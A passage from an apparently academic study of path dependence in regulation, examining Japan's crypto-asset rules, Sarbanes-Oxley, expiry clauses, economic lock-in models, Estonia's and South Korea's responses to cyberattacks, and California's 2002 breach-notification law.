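But no attempt to change the classification failed, and the one that succeeded was quick. The FSA published a discussion paper in April 2025 and received broad support, and the law followed fifteen months later. The change was easier because the FSA administers both statutes, so no agency lost jurisdiction, and because only 27 firms had to adapt. So the classification does not support the strong claim. It lasted nine years mainly because nobody tried very hard to replace it.

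Other parts of the first response have survived the move. Registered exchanges are still responsible for their customers' coins and must keep them separate from their own, and the council wanted equivalent rules in the securities law. It also recommended keeping the old definition of a crypto asset, which depends on whether people can use a token to pay strangers, or swap it for one that they can. Bringing a coin under a law for investors because people can spend it would be an effect of the choice made in 2015. The rules on separating assets are weaker evidence of path dependence, because the return of money to FTX Japan's customers is reason enough to keep them.

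### Enron and the remedies on the shelf

The argument that legislators in a crisis enact whatever proposals already exist is best known from American company law. Enron, an energy trader in Houston, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-balance-sheet partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress mostly concluded that auditors and directors had been too close to Enron's managers to check them. It could instead have treated the failure as a crime for prosecutors, or as a fault in the accounting rules that had let the partnerships stay hidden.

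Remedies for that problem already existed. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, had tried to stop auditors selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, but settled for much less after the large accounting firms fought the plan. A mild bill passed the House in April 2002. A stronger one by Senator Paul Sarbanes was moving slowly until 25 June, when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had wrongly accounted for $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0 three weeks later, and the president signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

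Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, attacked the law in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She examined four of its requirements: wholly independent audit committees, the ban on most consulting by auditors, the ban on most company loans to executives, and personal certification of the accounts by chief executives and finance chiefs. She argued that most of the research available at the time gave no reason to expect these requirements to prevent another Enron. Most studies of consulting, for example, had found no link between an auditor's consulting fees and worse audits. Congress had hardly discussed this evidence. In her account, people who had long wanted these rules offered them as the answer to the crisis, and legislators facing an election had neither the time nor the wish to ask whether the rules addressed it.

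Romano is convincing about the process, though not every rule came from an existing proposal. The loan ban replaced a disclosure requirement late in the process, on the Senate floor. Her judgement of the rules themselves is more doubtful. Prentice and Spence replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (2007) that the research, especially the later studies, was more favourable to the act than she allowed. A remedy also isn't bad just because it is old. Much of the Oil Pollution Act had been proposed years before the Exxon Valdez spill, and few people criticise it for that.

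Section 404 of the act, which is not among Romano's four requirements, has cost companies the most. It requires managers to report on their company's internal financial controls and the auditor to check them. The SEC expected this to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, but a survey of mostly large companies put the average at more than $4 million in the first year. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than a hundred studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and found that these costs had fallen over time and that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that nobody could say whether the act had been worth it overall. Congress exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check in 2010 and newly listed ones, for up to five years, in 2012, but left the rest of the requirement in place.

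### Expiry clauses

In 2005, and at greater length in *Regulating in the Dark* (2014), Romano proposed that financial laws passed in a crisis should lapse after a fixed number of years unless the legislature voted to renew them. By then people would know more about what had gone wrong and what the rules had cost. She also wanted regulators to have wide powers to grant exemptions in the meantime.

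John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objected in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that this would hand the decision to the industry. Investors are numerous and scattered, he argued, and get their way only when a scandal has made them angry. Five years later they have gone back to their own affairs, while banks and accounting firms still have their lobbyists. On this view, a hasty law is the only kind investors are likely to get, and an expiry date would mostly give its opponents a chance to end it.

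The record of expiry clauses outside finance supports neither argument very well. When Congress widened surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, it set sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two repeatedly until they lapsed in March 2020. The deadlines forced debates, but these seldom led to repeal, perhaps because the agencies that used the powers were as well organised as banks.

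Japan has used a milder device, a mandatory review, in the same field as its crypto rules. When parliament tightened the law on credit cards in 2008, it required the government to review the changes five years after they took effect. The review gave a new consumer agency the chance to ask for more protection against fraudulent online merchants. Kozuka reports that the agency won a duty on card intermediaries to monitor the merchants they sign up, but not a right for customers to withhold payment on purchases that they settle the following month. The review reopened the law without a scandal. But the agency was created only in 2009, and without it the government would probably have heard mostly from the card industry.

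## Why an early response can become hard to undo

Japan reclassified crypto assets in little more than a year, but South Korea has been loosening network separation since 2024 and has still not ended it. If Pierson is right about increasing returns, a rule becomes harder to undo when each later decision makes keeping it more valuable. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen and when it can't.

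### Chance and preference

The simplest model is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same letter, and repeats this indefinitely. Here, A and B stand for two regulatory styles, such as detailed technical rules and general principles, and each draw represents a country's next rule.

The first draw is equally likely to give an A or a B. If it gives an A, the urn holds two As and one B, and A's share is 2/3. The next draw raises that share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the expected share is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is still 2/3. *Stochastic Processes and Financial Mathematics*, a set of lecture notes, proves that the same holds after every draw, so A's expected long-run share always equals its present share. After three As in a row, the urn holds four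 As and one B, and the expected share is 4/5. The first draw moved the expected share from 1/2 to 2/3, but the hundredth can change it by less than one percentage point.

An expected share is an average. *The Pólya Urn* (2019) shows that, from a balanced start, every final mix is equally likely. Even after a first A, B ends up with the larger share one time in four, and after three As, one time in sixteen. Early draws therefore strongly affect the final mix, but they never rule out any outcome. The urn model also leaves out people's preferences.

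Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, put preferences in. He imagined buyers choosing between two technologies, where some buyers start out preferring A and others B, and where each adoption of a technology makes it worth more to the next buyer. The same model works for regulators, with invented numbers. A regulator prefers style B by 3 units, and each existing rule in a style adds 1 unit to that style, because officials know how to run it and firms have adapted to it. With four A rules and one B rule in force, A is worth 4 and B is worth 3 + 1, and the regulator doesn't mind which it uses. With a fifth A rule, A is worth 5. The regulator now chooses A, although it still thinks B the better style. In general it chooses A whenever

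(number of A rules) − (number of B rules) > 3.

Its choice then adds another rule to A's lead, and from that point everyone chooses A.

A can get far ahead even if half the regulators prefer B. In Arthur's model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, so the lead rises and falls until it crosses a threshold. In regulation, the order of incidents could have the same effect. A hack puts security officials, who prefer A, in charge, and a fraud brings in consumer officials, who prefer B. If each group prefers its style by 3 units and they take charge equally often, one style gets four rules ahead after sixteen decisions on average, and the two styles are equally likely to win. The odds also depend on how strong each group's preference is. If security officials prefer A by only 1 unit while consumer officials still prefer B by 3, a two-rule lead for B is enough to win over the security officials,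 and A wins just one time in three.

Arthur concluded that small subsidies or taxes stop working after lock-in. An inducement of slightly more than 1 unit would bring the regulator back to B when A leads by four rules, but it would take more than 17 units when A leads by twenty. But he noted that two technologies can coexist if the gains from adoption level off. Suppose officials and firms learn everything there is to learn from three A rules, so that A is never worth more than 3 units. A regulator who prefers B by 3 units then never has a reason to give up B. Whether a regulatory style locks in therefore depends on whether the benefits of staying with it keep growing.

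### When a common standard stops paying

In Arthur's model, each buyer chooses a technology once and never switches, so the model explains why a country's next rule resembles its last one. It does not cover replacing old rules, which international coordination usually requires.

In another invented example, several countries consider a common standard that would be worth 12 units to each, because firms could then sell the same product everywhere. Replacing a national rule costs 2 units. A country with two national rules gains 12 − 4 = 8 by switching, one with five gains 2, one with six gains nothing, and one with eight loses 4. If a country writes one rule a year after its first incident, it would gain from joining for only five years.

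The countries' decisions also depend on each other. Suppose only two countries are involved, one with three rules and the other with eight, and the standard is worth nothing unless both adopt it. If both did, the first would gain 6 units and the second would lose 4. Together they would gain 2, but the second will refuse unless the first pays it between 4 and 6.

A national government can settle such a problem by ordering everyone to switch, but nobody can give that order to sovereign states. The British parliament ended the "gauge war" between railways with an act of 1846. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) gives this as an example of a single political decision setting the course of an industry.

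### Where the feedback comes from

Pierson reports that Arthur traced increasing returns in technology to set-up costs, learning, coordination and people's expectations of what others will choose, and that the economist Douglass North found all four in institutions. In regulation, the feedback has at least five sources that are more tangible than these.

One reason an early response can become hard to undo is that a new rule often brings a new office, with a budget and staff whose careers depend on the rule. The staff then take part in every later discussion of whether to keep it. Japan's consumer agency, for example, pressed for stricter card rules in a review that the card industry would otherwise have dominated. Sometimes the people who design an agency want it to be hard to change. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson cites, argued that legislators who expect to lose power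 protect their agencies from the next government, and to do so often "purposely create structures that even they cannot control".

Firms' spending on compliance also makes a rule harder to undo. Once a firm has a system that meets the rule, continuing to comply costs little, while a different rule would require a large new investment. Pierson dislikes the phrase "sunk costs" here because economists hold that people should ignore money they cannot recover. The cost of complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act fell over the years, which left companies with less to gain from repeal. Established firms may even come to favor an expensive rule if it keeps newcomers out.

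A rule can also become hard to undo because some people make a living from it. North remarked that where institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Similarly, a rule that requires an outside check will lead people to invest in the skills to perform it. Section 404 gave auditors a new service that most listed companies had to buy, and auditors have more reason to defend the requirement than any single shareholder has to attack it.

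Later laws and court rulings also borrow from earlier ones. When Japan moved crypto assets into securities law, its advisers recommended keeping the definition from payments law. Each statute or judgment that reuses a definition adds to what legislatures must amend, or courts must reconsider, to change it. This source of difficulty seems the least likely to level off, because a firm learns to comply with a rule once, while legislators and judges can keep citing it for as long as it exists.

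Officials fear blame for relaxing a rule. If a regulator keeps a useless rule, thousands of firms lose a little money every year, but few people notice. When an attack follows the lifting of a rule, everyone knows who lifted it, whether or not the rule would have stopped the attack. Pierson argues more broadly that politicians face the drawbacks of a change at once, while the benefits usually arrive under someone else. His example is David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Pierson also thinks that people tend to absorb evidence that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest. Supporters of a security rule can easily take a quiet year as evidence that it works and a bad year as evidence that it should be stricter.

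But fear of blame does not always keep regulators from removing a rule. The Korean commission went ahead with its plans to phase out network separation despite the breaches of autumn 2026.

### The objection that lock-in is rare

Some economists doubt that people often get stuck with an option worse than one they could have had. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone always parts their hair on the left because they once happened to do so. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known it would. In the third, people pass up a better option even though they know or could have known that it was worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third as a failure, and they think markets seldom produce it.

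*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reprints a table of payoffs that Arthur published in 1989. In it, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first adopter takes A, and so does everyone who follows, although after a hundred adoptions A is worth only 20 and B would have been worth 34. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the owner of B can profit from this difference by paying early adopters to take B and recovering the cost from later ones, and can outbid the owner of A because B will be worth more in the end. They add that buyers who foresee where the market is heading will choose B without any payment.

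Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the usual examples. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for two years, yet buyers soon moved to VHS, which could record for longer. Arthur had called the QWERTY keyboard "manifestly inefficient" and mentioned reports that August Dvorak's rival layout was 35 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most such claims to Dvorak's own writings, and found that he had supervised the US Navy study often cited to support them.

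Pierson argues that politics has few of the mechanisms that help markets correct poor early choices. Nobody owns a regulatory style, so nobody can subsidise its first users and profit from later ones. An agency does not go bankrupt because a foreign agency does the job better, and its customers usually cannot leave. Without prices, it is hard to tell whether a rule is working, let alone which part of it is at fault. Constitutions and treaties add further obstacles, such as the European Union's requirement that all governments agree to certain changes.

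Liebowitz and Margolis concede part of this. They are less confident that people avoid lock-in "where law evolves from law", because judges and legislators who build on precedent find it harder to jump to something different. But they also cite a study of American state laws on limited liability companies by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein, who found that the statutes tended strongly to become alike, but that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. That counts against the strong claim. However, company law is unusually close to a market, because a business can register in another state if it prefers that state's statute, whereas a bank cannot escape its country's security rules so easily.

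The internet may be a better example of lock-in to an inferior option. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the internet's designers wrote the early protocols for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers were already warning about weak computer security in 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris but left the weaknesses in place, and Bommasani and colleagues consider them effectively locked in by 2002. The earlier warnings make it hard to argue that nobody knew of the problem. To meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, though, one would also have to show that a secure redesign in 1988 would have been worth its cost, and the report does not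 attempt this.

The objection is less damaging for regulation than it looks. In the invented example above, the country with eight national rules is right to refuse the common standard, because the disadvantages of joining outweigh the benefits. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call that refusal a mistake. But the country's early rules made joining a bad choice, and the strong claim requires nothing more.

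### Change without repeal

A rule may change substantially even if nobody can repeal it. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen has objected that models of path dependence based on the QWERTY keyboard make politics look too accidental at the start and too rigid afterwards. She and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck described several ways institutions change gradually, including layering, drift and conversion.

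Japan changed its payments law after the Coincheck theft by layering new rules onto existing ones. Layering appeals to legislators because they can strengthen or redirect a policy without defeating its supporters, but it also raises the cost of switching later. In the coordination example, each new layer adds 2 units to the cost of joining the common standard, so a country that goes from four rules to seven can pass the point where joining is worthwhile without ever deciding against it.

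*Drift* happens when a rule's text stays the same but its effects change because the world has changed. Korea's separation rule, for example, became a heavier burden on banks as software moved online. Drift can also weaken a rule, when new products fall outside its definitions. It gives governments a growing reason to replace a rule. If drift raised the value of the common standard from 12 units to 20, switching would be worthwhile for a country with up to nine rules. Drift also makes it harder to judge whether a response has lasted, since the same text may now have a different effect.

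In *conversion*, officials or courts use an existing rule for a new purpose. The Japanese regulator did something close to this in 2022, when it used a power from securities law to stop FTX Japan's assets from leaving the country. Conversion requires no vote, so a government that cannot pass a new law can still use it, but only where an existing power fits.

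## Cyberattacks: Estonia after 2007 and South Korea after 2013

Cyberattacks hit banks in Estonia in 2007 and in South Korea in 2013, and both countries adopted new policies in response. Estonia mostly set up organisations and trained people, while South Korea instructed its financial firms to keep their internal networks off the internet. By 2026 the Estonian organisations had dealt with several threats quite unlike the 2007 attacks, and the Korean regulator was looking for a safe way to withdraw its instruction.

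### Three weeks in Tallinn

In April 2007 the Estonian government removed a Soviet-era monument from the centre of Tallinn. The Soviet Union had occupied Estonia from the Second World War until 1991, and relations between the Estonian majority and the Russian minority were still wary. Riots followed, in which one person died. Attackers then carried out three weeks of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers send a website so many requests at once that ordinary visitors cannot get through. They hit banks, news sites and government pages, most heavily on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the war. The Russian government refused to cooperate with the investigation.

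When Estonia was attacked in 2007, governments seldom admitted that they had suffered cyberattacks. The political scientist Logan Carmichael interviewed the officials involved and reports that some thought an admission would be embarrassing and harm Estonia's image abroad. The government made the attacks public anyway.

In 2008 Estonia published a national cybersecurity strategy, one of the first in the world. The Ministry of Defence led the drafting and concluded that cybersecurity should be mainly a civilian task under the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. One might have expected the Ministry of Defence to keep the task, since the BBC had reported the attacks under the headline "Estonia hit by Moscow cyber war".

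The new arrangement strengthened the State Information System Authority (RIA), which employed some of the government's best technical staff. RIA gained the power to audit other government bodies' compliance with security requirements. Estonia also founded a Cyber Defence League, now a unit of its volunteer defence force. Universities in Tallinn and Tartu started master's programmes in cybersecurity, at first with money from the Ministry of Defence.

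### Plans older than the attacks

NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence is the best-known result of the attacks, but it owes less to them than the other results do. The centre, which runs research, training and exercises for the alliance and its partners, opened in Tallinn in 2008, but the proposal for it dated from 2004. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, was among those who told Carmichael that the attacks won support for the idea. As with the American oil pollution law, an incident helped an existing proposal go through, and nobody can say how long the centre would have taken without it.

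Estonia was also an unusually good target because of choices it had made earlier. *Cybersecurity Governance Responses in the Estonian Digital Governance Model, 2007–2023* (Carmichael, 2026) describes a new state that had few old computer systems to replace and saw an opportunity in information technology. From 1997 a programme called Tiger Leap put computers in 560 schools and trained more than 10,000 teachers. The two largest banks offered the government the platforms behind their online banking. In 2005 Estonia became the first country to offer internet voting in nationwide elections. A country that did less online would have lost less in the 2007 attacks, but it would also have had fewer specialists to call on.

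Jaan Priisalu, a senior researcher at the NATO centre, gave more weight to this earlier history than to the attacks. In ERR's *Estonia's reaction to cyber attacks influenced global security policy*, he said that Estonia's preparation had begun when it regained its independence, and called the attacks "a catalyst that helped getting the message across" to politicians and the public. He said that in 2007 Estonia had specialists who knew one another well enough to improvise a defence, but it had no plan of action and no system for responding. According to Priisalu, the attacks led officials to start taking the subject seriously.

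The decision to put a civilian ministry in charge also had earlier causes. The economy ministry already worked with the companies building Estonia's digital services, and the government wanted those services to keep growing. Mahoney's definition of path dependence requires a first step that earlier conditions cannot explain, but they explain much of this decision. The decision to go public fits the definition better, because officials disagreed about it and had almost no precedent to follow.

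### Ten interviews

Much of this account rests on ten interviews that Carmichael conducted between November 2022 and April 2023 with current and former officials from the defence and economy ministries, RIA, the electoral authorities, the presidency and the Government Office. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours. Carmichael asked the officials about their role in each crisis, what the government had done, how it had decided on that response, and which alternatives it had considered and rejected.

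Two studies came out of these interviews. Carmichael (2025), in *Crafting a Cybersecurity Governance Ecosystem*, traced how responsibility moved from the military to civilians and found that Estonian officials had never written down an agreed meaning of "cybersecurity governance". They worked from an informal understanding and usually sorted out overlapping roles through personal contacts or RIA's audits. The other study, on decisions after crises, compared the 2007 attacks with a flaw in the national identity card in 2017, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

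Capoccia and Kelemen recommend asking about rejected alternatives, and few studies of regulation can put the question to the people who made the decision. But the two studies do not confirm each other, since they draw on the same ten people. All ten were insiders, and none came from a bank, a newspaper or the political opposition. Some were recalling events from fifteen years earlier. Carmichael acknowledges that they may have misremembered and that officials like to present their work favourably, so she checked what they said against public documents and news reports. When replies to her requests slowed down, a former president offered to be copied into the reminders, which often worked and also suggests how small and friendly the circle was.

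The study of crises is also limited because it treats all four events as critical junctures from the start and uses "path dependence" only in the weak sense that later decisions followed from earlier ones. The 2022 invasion does not look much like a juncture even by the interviewees' account. They said that Estonia had been preparing since Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, and the government had set aside extra money for cybersecurity in January 2022, the month before the invasion.

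### A flaw in 800,000 identity cards

In the summer of 2017, Czech researchers found that the chips in roughly 800,000 Estonian identity cards, about two thirds of the total, generated cryptographic keys in a predictable way. With enough computing power, an attacker could work out a card's private key from its public key and impersonate the holder. Estonians used the cards to sign documents, deal with the government and vote online, and local elections were due in October.

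RIA led the technical response, although the problem was very different from the floods of traffic in 2007. Its staff worked on a repair, tried to exploit the flaw themselves and watched dark-web criminal markets for anyone selling an exploit. The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, told the public about the flaw at a press conference six days after the researchers disclosed it. Some officials wanted to drop online voting, but the government soon rejected the idea. The repairs arrived only in late October and early November, so Estonia held an online election while many cards still had the flaw. The number of people voting online hardly changed. No one is known to have exploited the flaw, though a tool for doing so appeared for sale after the government had decided to suspend the affected cards' certificates.

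Several officials told Carmichael that Estonia's openness in 2017 followed the precedent it set in 2007. RIA published a paper on the lessons it had learned, whereas the government kept the equivalent papers after 2007 internal. However, an Estonian paper on the lessons of Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia is still unpublished, and one official said that denial-of-service attacks are "safe" to announce because they embarrass a country less than other attacks do.

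Estonia faced a similar episode in August 2022, when the government removed a Soviet-era tank from display in the border town of Narva and the largest denial-of-service attacks since 2007 followed. These attacks did far less harm than those of 2007. The interviewees attributed this to better technology for absorbing such traffic, more public money and closer cooperation with companies. Because the technology had improved everywhere, Estonia's institutions can take only part of the credit.

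Estonia doesn't support the strong claim on the three tests. Officials did have other options in 2007, since they could have kept quiet or left the subject with the Ministry of Defence. But the conditions that produced the response remain. Russia is still hostile, and Estonia has moved more and more of its public services online, declaring them fully digital in early 2025. The agency is still needed, so its survival is not evidence of lock-in. The government has also found the arrangement fairly easy to change. On 1 January 2025, without an attack to prompt it, the government moved responsibility for cybersecurity again, to a new Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, to bring its digital systems and legislation closer together.

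The identity card is probably the strongest candidate for lock-in in Estonia. The country's dependence on it began before the 2007 attacks and grew with every service that accepted it. In 2017 the government could ask people to vote on paper or identify themselves in other ways for a few weeks, but giving up the card was hardly an option.

### A rule about cables

After the 2013 attack, South Korea required financial firms to physically separate their networks by the end of 2014, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Sector AI Adoption... Authorities Push for Network Separation Regulation Improvement*. Physical separation means using different cables and machines. A weaker version, logical separation, uses software to divide one machine in two.

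The rule made sense as a response to an attack that had paralysed bank networks. Most malicious software arrives through a web page or an email, and it cannot spread from the computer that opens them to the one that moves money if the two are not connected. Compliance is also easy to check, because an auditor can see whether a cable is plugged in.

The drawback of physical separation grew as software changed. In 2013 a bank typically bought a program and installed it on its own computers. Suppliers then increasingly ran programs on their own servers for customers to use over the internet, known as software as a service. By 2024, according to the Financial Services Commission, Korean financial firms could use such software only for certain office tasks, such as managing documents and personnel, and never for customers' credit information. They mostly could not use generative AI either, because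 the large models run on their suppliers' servers. Their developers could not work from home. Physical separation also hampered research into new services, as did restrictions on the use of personal credit data, which serve data protection as well as security.

Sangwon Park, president of the Financial Security Institute, which tests and advises Korean financial firms, said in a speech that the firms had concentrated on complying with the rule and had been passive about investing in security, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *AX Accelerates* (2026). According to an interview with him in the same newspaper's *Security Investment Determines Financial Digital Competitiveness* (2026), Korean financial firms spent about 6 to 7 per cent of their IT budgets on security, roughly half the share at large American banks such as JP Morgan. He explained that the barrier had let firms block outside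 attacks fairly cheaply, and he recommended spending 13 to 14 per cent.

If Sangwon Park is right, the network separation rule reinforced itself in another way besides the usual ones, such as compliance spending and fear of blame. Each year of separation left firms with less experience of defending an open network, so removing the rule became more dangerous even if the rule had not become more effective. The rule could therefore help create a good reason for regulators to keep it.

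The evidence for this is only suggestive. Nobody knows what Korean firms would have spent without the rule, and JP Morgan is a much larger and more exposed bank than any of them. Sangwon Park also has an interest in firms spending more on security, since they will probably then need the institute more. The institute planned to raise its research staff from 70 to about 100 by the end of 2026. But the commission's behaviour fits this explanation. When it began to open the barrier, it let the biggest firms go first, saying it could not expect the same security skills from every firm.

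### Loosening by stages

Over the years the authorities had made exceptions to the barrier for some cloud services, remote work and research networks. The roadmap of August 2024 was the first attempt to plan an end to the whole system. Its main tool was the regulatory sandbox, in which the regulator temporarily exempts individual firms from a rule, under conditions. Firms could apply through the sandbox to use generative AI, and online software for security and managing customer relations. The commission also promised to let researchers work with pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the details that identify a person. Firms might handle real credit data later, once the commission had seen how these experiments went.

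This was slow because each firm needed approval for each program. Between September 2023 and January 2026, 32 firms received permission for 85 programs, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026). The commission considered this enough experience to make the exemption permanent. It published a draft on 19 January 2026. The exemption took effect on 20 April, allowing firms to use online software for administrative work without asking first.

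Under the exemption, the Financial Security Institute must screen each program in advance. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026), firms must also keep strict controls on the computers and phones that connect to the program, and check every six months that they are complying. The exemption does not cover data that identify customers or describe their credit, so a bank could use an online service for staff appraisals but not for loan decisions.

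In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because its hacking ability had increased sharply. The Korean authorities set up a task force on AI cyber threats the same month. On 21 May the commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, announced an urgent easing of the separation rule for firms that wanted to use AI for security, citing Mythos as the reason, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Eokwon*.

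The case for easing the barrier was now about defence. Banks could use advanced models to find holes in their systems before attackers did, but the best models ran outside the bank, so the barrier against hackers also blocked access to them.

The Financial Services Commission set out the details the next day, at a meeting with the firms' security chiefs. Each chosen firm would receive a one-year no-action letter, a written promise that the regulator would not penalise it. To be eligible, a firm needed at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 regular staff. The firms had to put other safeguards in place and report what they found to the government, which would use the reports to write guidelines for everyone else.

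By 18 June the commission had chosen the first ten firms. In September it lowered the threshold for ordinary financial companies to 2 trillion won and 300 staff, and admitted electronic payment companies under separate criteria. The Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) reports that 75 firms were eligible and that the commission would choose 15, with letters due in October. In May the commission had planned to deal with all the remaining applicants in the last quarter, but by September it had not decided the date or size of the third round.

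Fear of blame affects firms as well as officials. Repairing a flaw in a bank's software can interrupt its services, and the bank may put off the repair if it fears a penalty for the interruption. MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats* (2026) reports that in July the commission's Immunity Review Committee approved protection for firms whose systems go down during AI security tests or repairs.

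### Whether it took a second shock

The loosening began without an incident. The roadmap came out twenty months before Mythos, and the commission had drafted the exemption for online software by January 2026. These changes came from drift, as the software that firms wanted to buy moved online.

Mythos seems to have sped up the commission's work. The exemption for online software took effect twenty months after the roadmap, but the commission chose the first ten firms for AI testing within four weeks of announcing the scheme. That comparison exaggerates the effect of Mythos, because a one-year letter for ten firms is a much smaller step than a permanent exemption for the whole industry. A better sign of its influence is that in May the commission began to consider lifting the rule completely for the most capable firms, whereas in 2024 it had left the move to a new system as a medium- to long-term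 goal.

Mythos also gave officials a security argument for relaxing the rule. Until 2026, people who wanted it relaxed mostly argued from convenience and competitiveness, and anyone defending it could point to the next attack. After Mythos, officials could also expect blame for keeping the rule if an attacker with an advanced model broke into a bank that had not been allowed to use one. This kind of shock is unusual. An ordinary breach makes a security rule look more necessary, however badly the rule works, but the rule seemed to make this threat worse.

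Even so, the commission was responding to what Mythos could do and did not point to any damage it had done in Korea. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear gain in its ability to find them. The Korean firms were supposed to use such models to find flaws, so the benefit was less certain than the threat.

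It is also possible that Mythos mainly gave the commission a good reason to do something it already wanted to do. If so, Mythos sped up an existing plan, as the 2007 attacks did for the NATO centre in Tallinn. In May the commission cited productivity as well as defence to justify the easing.

### A task and a method

After 2007 Estonia gave an agency, RIA, a task, so RIA could change how it worked without a new law. It dealt first with floods of traffic, then with faulty identity cards, and later with securing the remote property sales that Estonia introduced during the pandemic. By 2023 it ran a three-layer system in which a victim turns first to RIA, then to government IT centres that RIA supports, and finally to the Defence League's cyber unit. South Korea instead prescribed a method after 2013. The method became outdated as technology changed, and the authorities needed separate exceptions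 for cloud services, remote work, research, office software and AI.

The two countries faced different problems, though. The Estonian attackers blocked public websites, which have to be reachable from the internet, so network separation would not have helped. The Korean attack paralysed the banks' own systems, which separation can protect. The kind of attack therefore probably explains part of the difference in the response. The powers of the authority in charge, which explained much of the difference between the first bitcoin rules, also differed here. The Korean commission supervised financial firms and could give them orders, while the Estonian government was organising its own ministries.

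The two countries' approaches partly overlap. RIA audits other agencies against fixed requirements, so Estonia has prescriptions too, and South Korea has an expert body in the Financial Security Institute. Prescriptions also help firms without their own experts, because these firms can follow them without having to judge the risk. Estonia's informal way of working depends on a small community in a country of 1.3 million people. Carmichael expects Estonia's lessons to apply best to other small, highly digital democracies with a unitary government.

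South Korea comes closer than Estonia to meeting the three tests, since its rule has outlasted the software it was designed around and has taken years to loosen. But there is no firm evidence that officials could have responded differently in 2013. In its recent announcements, the commission explains why the rule was introduced, but not which options officials rejected. Logical separation was technically possible. The system the commission now favours, in which firms assess their own risks and are held responsible for their failures, may not have been viable then, because it needs security skills that many firms still lacked thirteen years later. If so, officials did as well as they could in 2013, but the rule made it harder for their successors to do better.

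As it leaves the rule, South Korea has been building something more like the Estonian arrangement. In May 2026 the commission announced a technology advisory group, a research institution at the Financial Security Institute and a support centre for firms that cannot cope with AI threats on their own. But the new exemptions still require particular techniques, such as encrypted connections and certified devices. If those techniques go out of date, the commission will have to amend its rules again.

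## Data breaches: notification law in the United States and identity numbers in South Korea

When a company loses its customers' personal data, a government can require it to notify them so that they can protect themselves. The government can also prescribe how companies must protect data and punish those that fail to do so. American states began by requiring notification, while South Korea has relied more on prescribed safeguards and penalties. Both countries have had many large breaches since, so it is possible to check whether a new incident changes a country's method or only makes it stricter.

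### A payroll database in California

In April 2002 a hacker broke into California's state payroll computers. They held the names, salaries and Social Security numbers of more than 260,000 state employees, who did not hear about the breach for two months, according to InformationWeek. American lenders use Social Security numbers to verify identity, so a thief can use a stolen number to borrow in the victim's name. The database included state legislators, according to the law firm Littler, so the people who would write any new rule were among the victims.

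Senator Steve Peace had introduced a privacy bill, Senate Bill 1386, on 12 February. Plural Policy's *SB 1386* shows that the Assembly first amended it on 6 June, about a week after the state announced the break-in. By 14 June the mutual fund industry was protesting against a clause that would make businesses disclose breaches. These dates suggest that the clause came after the break-in, but the idea may be older. According to IAPP's *California Sen. Joe Simitian hopes others pick up the privacy torch* (2012), Joe Simitian, an Assembly member who wrote a companion bill, held hearings and consulted the Berkeley law professor Deirdre Mulligan before proposing it.

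The Investment Company Institute (2002), the mutual funds' association, wrote to Peace that if companies had to tell anyone about a breach, they should tell the police, who could investigate. It estimated that notifying shareholders of a single breach at a firm with 15 million of them would cost about $5 million in postage. It warned that hackers enjoy publicity, and that a firm that never looked for breaches would never have to report one. It also complained that the bill would cover Californians' data wherever a company kept it, and accused California of "exporting its poor public policies to other states".

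The legislature passed the bill with no votes against it in either house's final vote, and the governor signed it on 25 September. From July 2003, businesses and state agencies had to tell Californians when someone had stolen, or probably stolen, their unencrypted personal data.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) quotes Simitian's later list of what produced the law, which begins with "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and goes on to a news story on page three. Mahoney's definition of path dependence requires an accidental beginning, and few laws have a better claim to one, although politicians like to tell such stories.

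### From letters to Californians to fifty state laws

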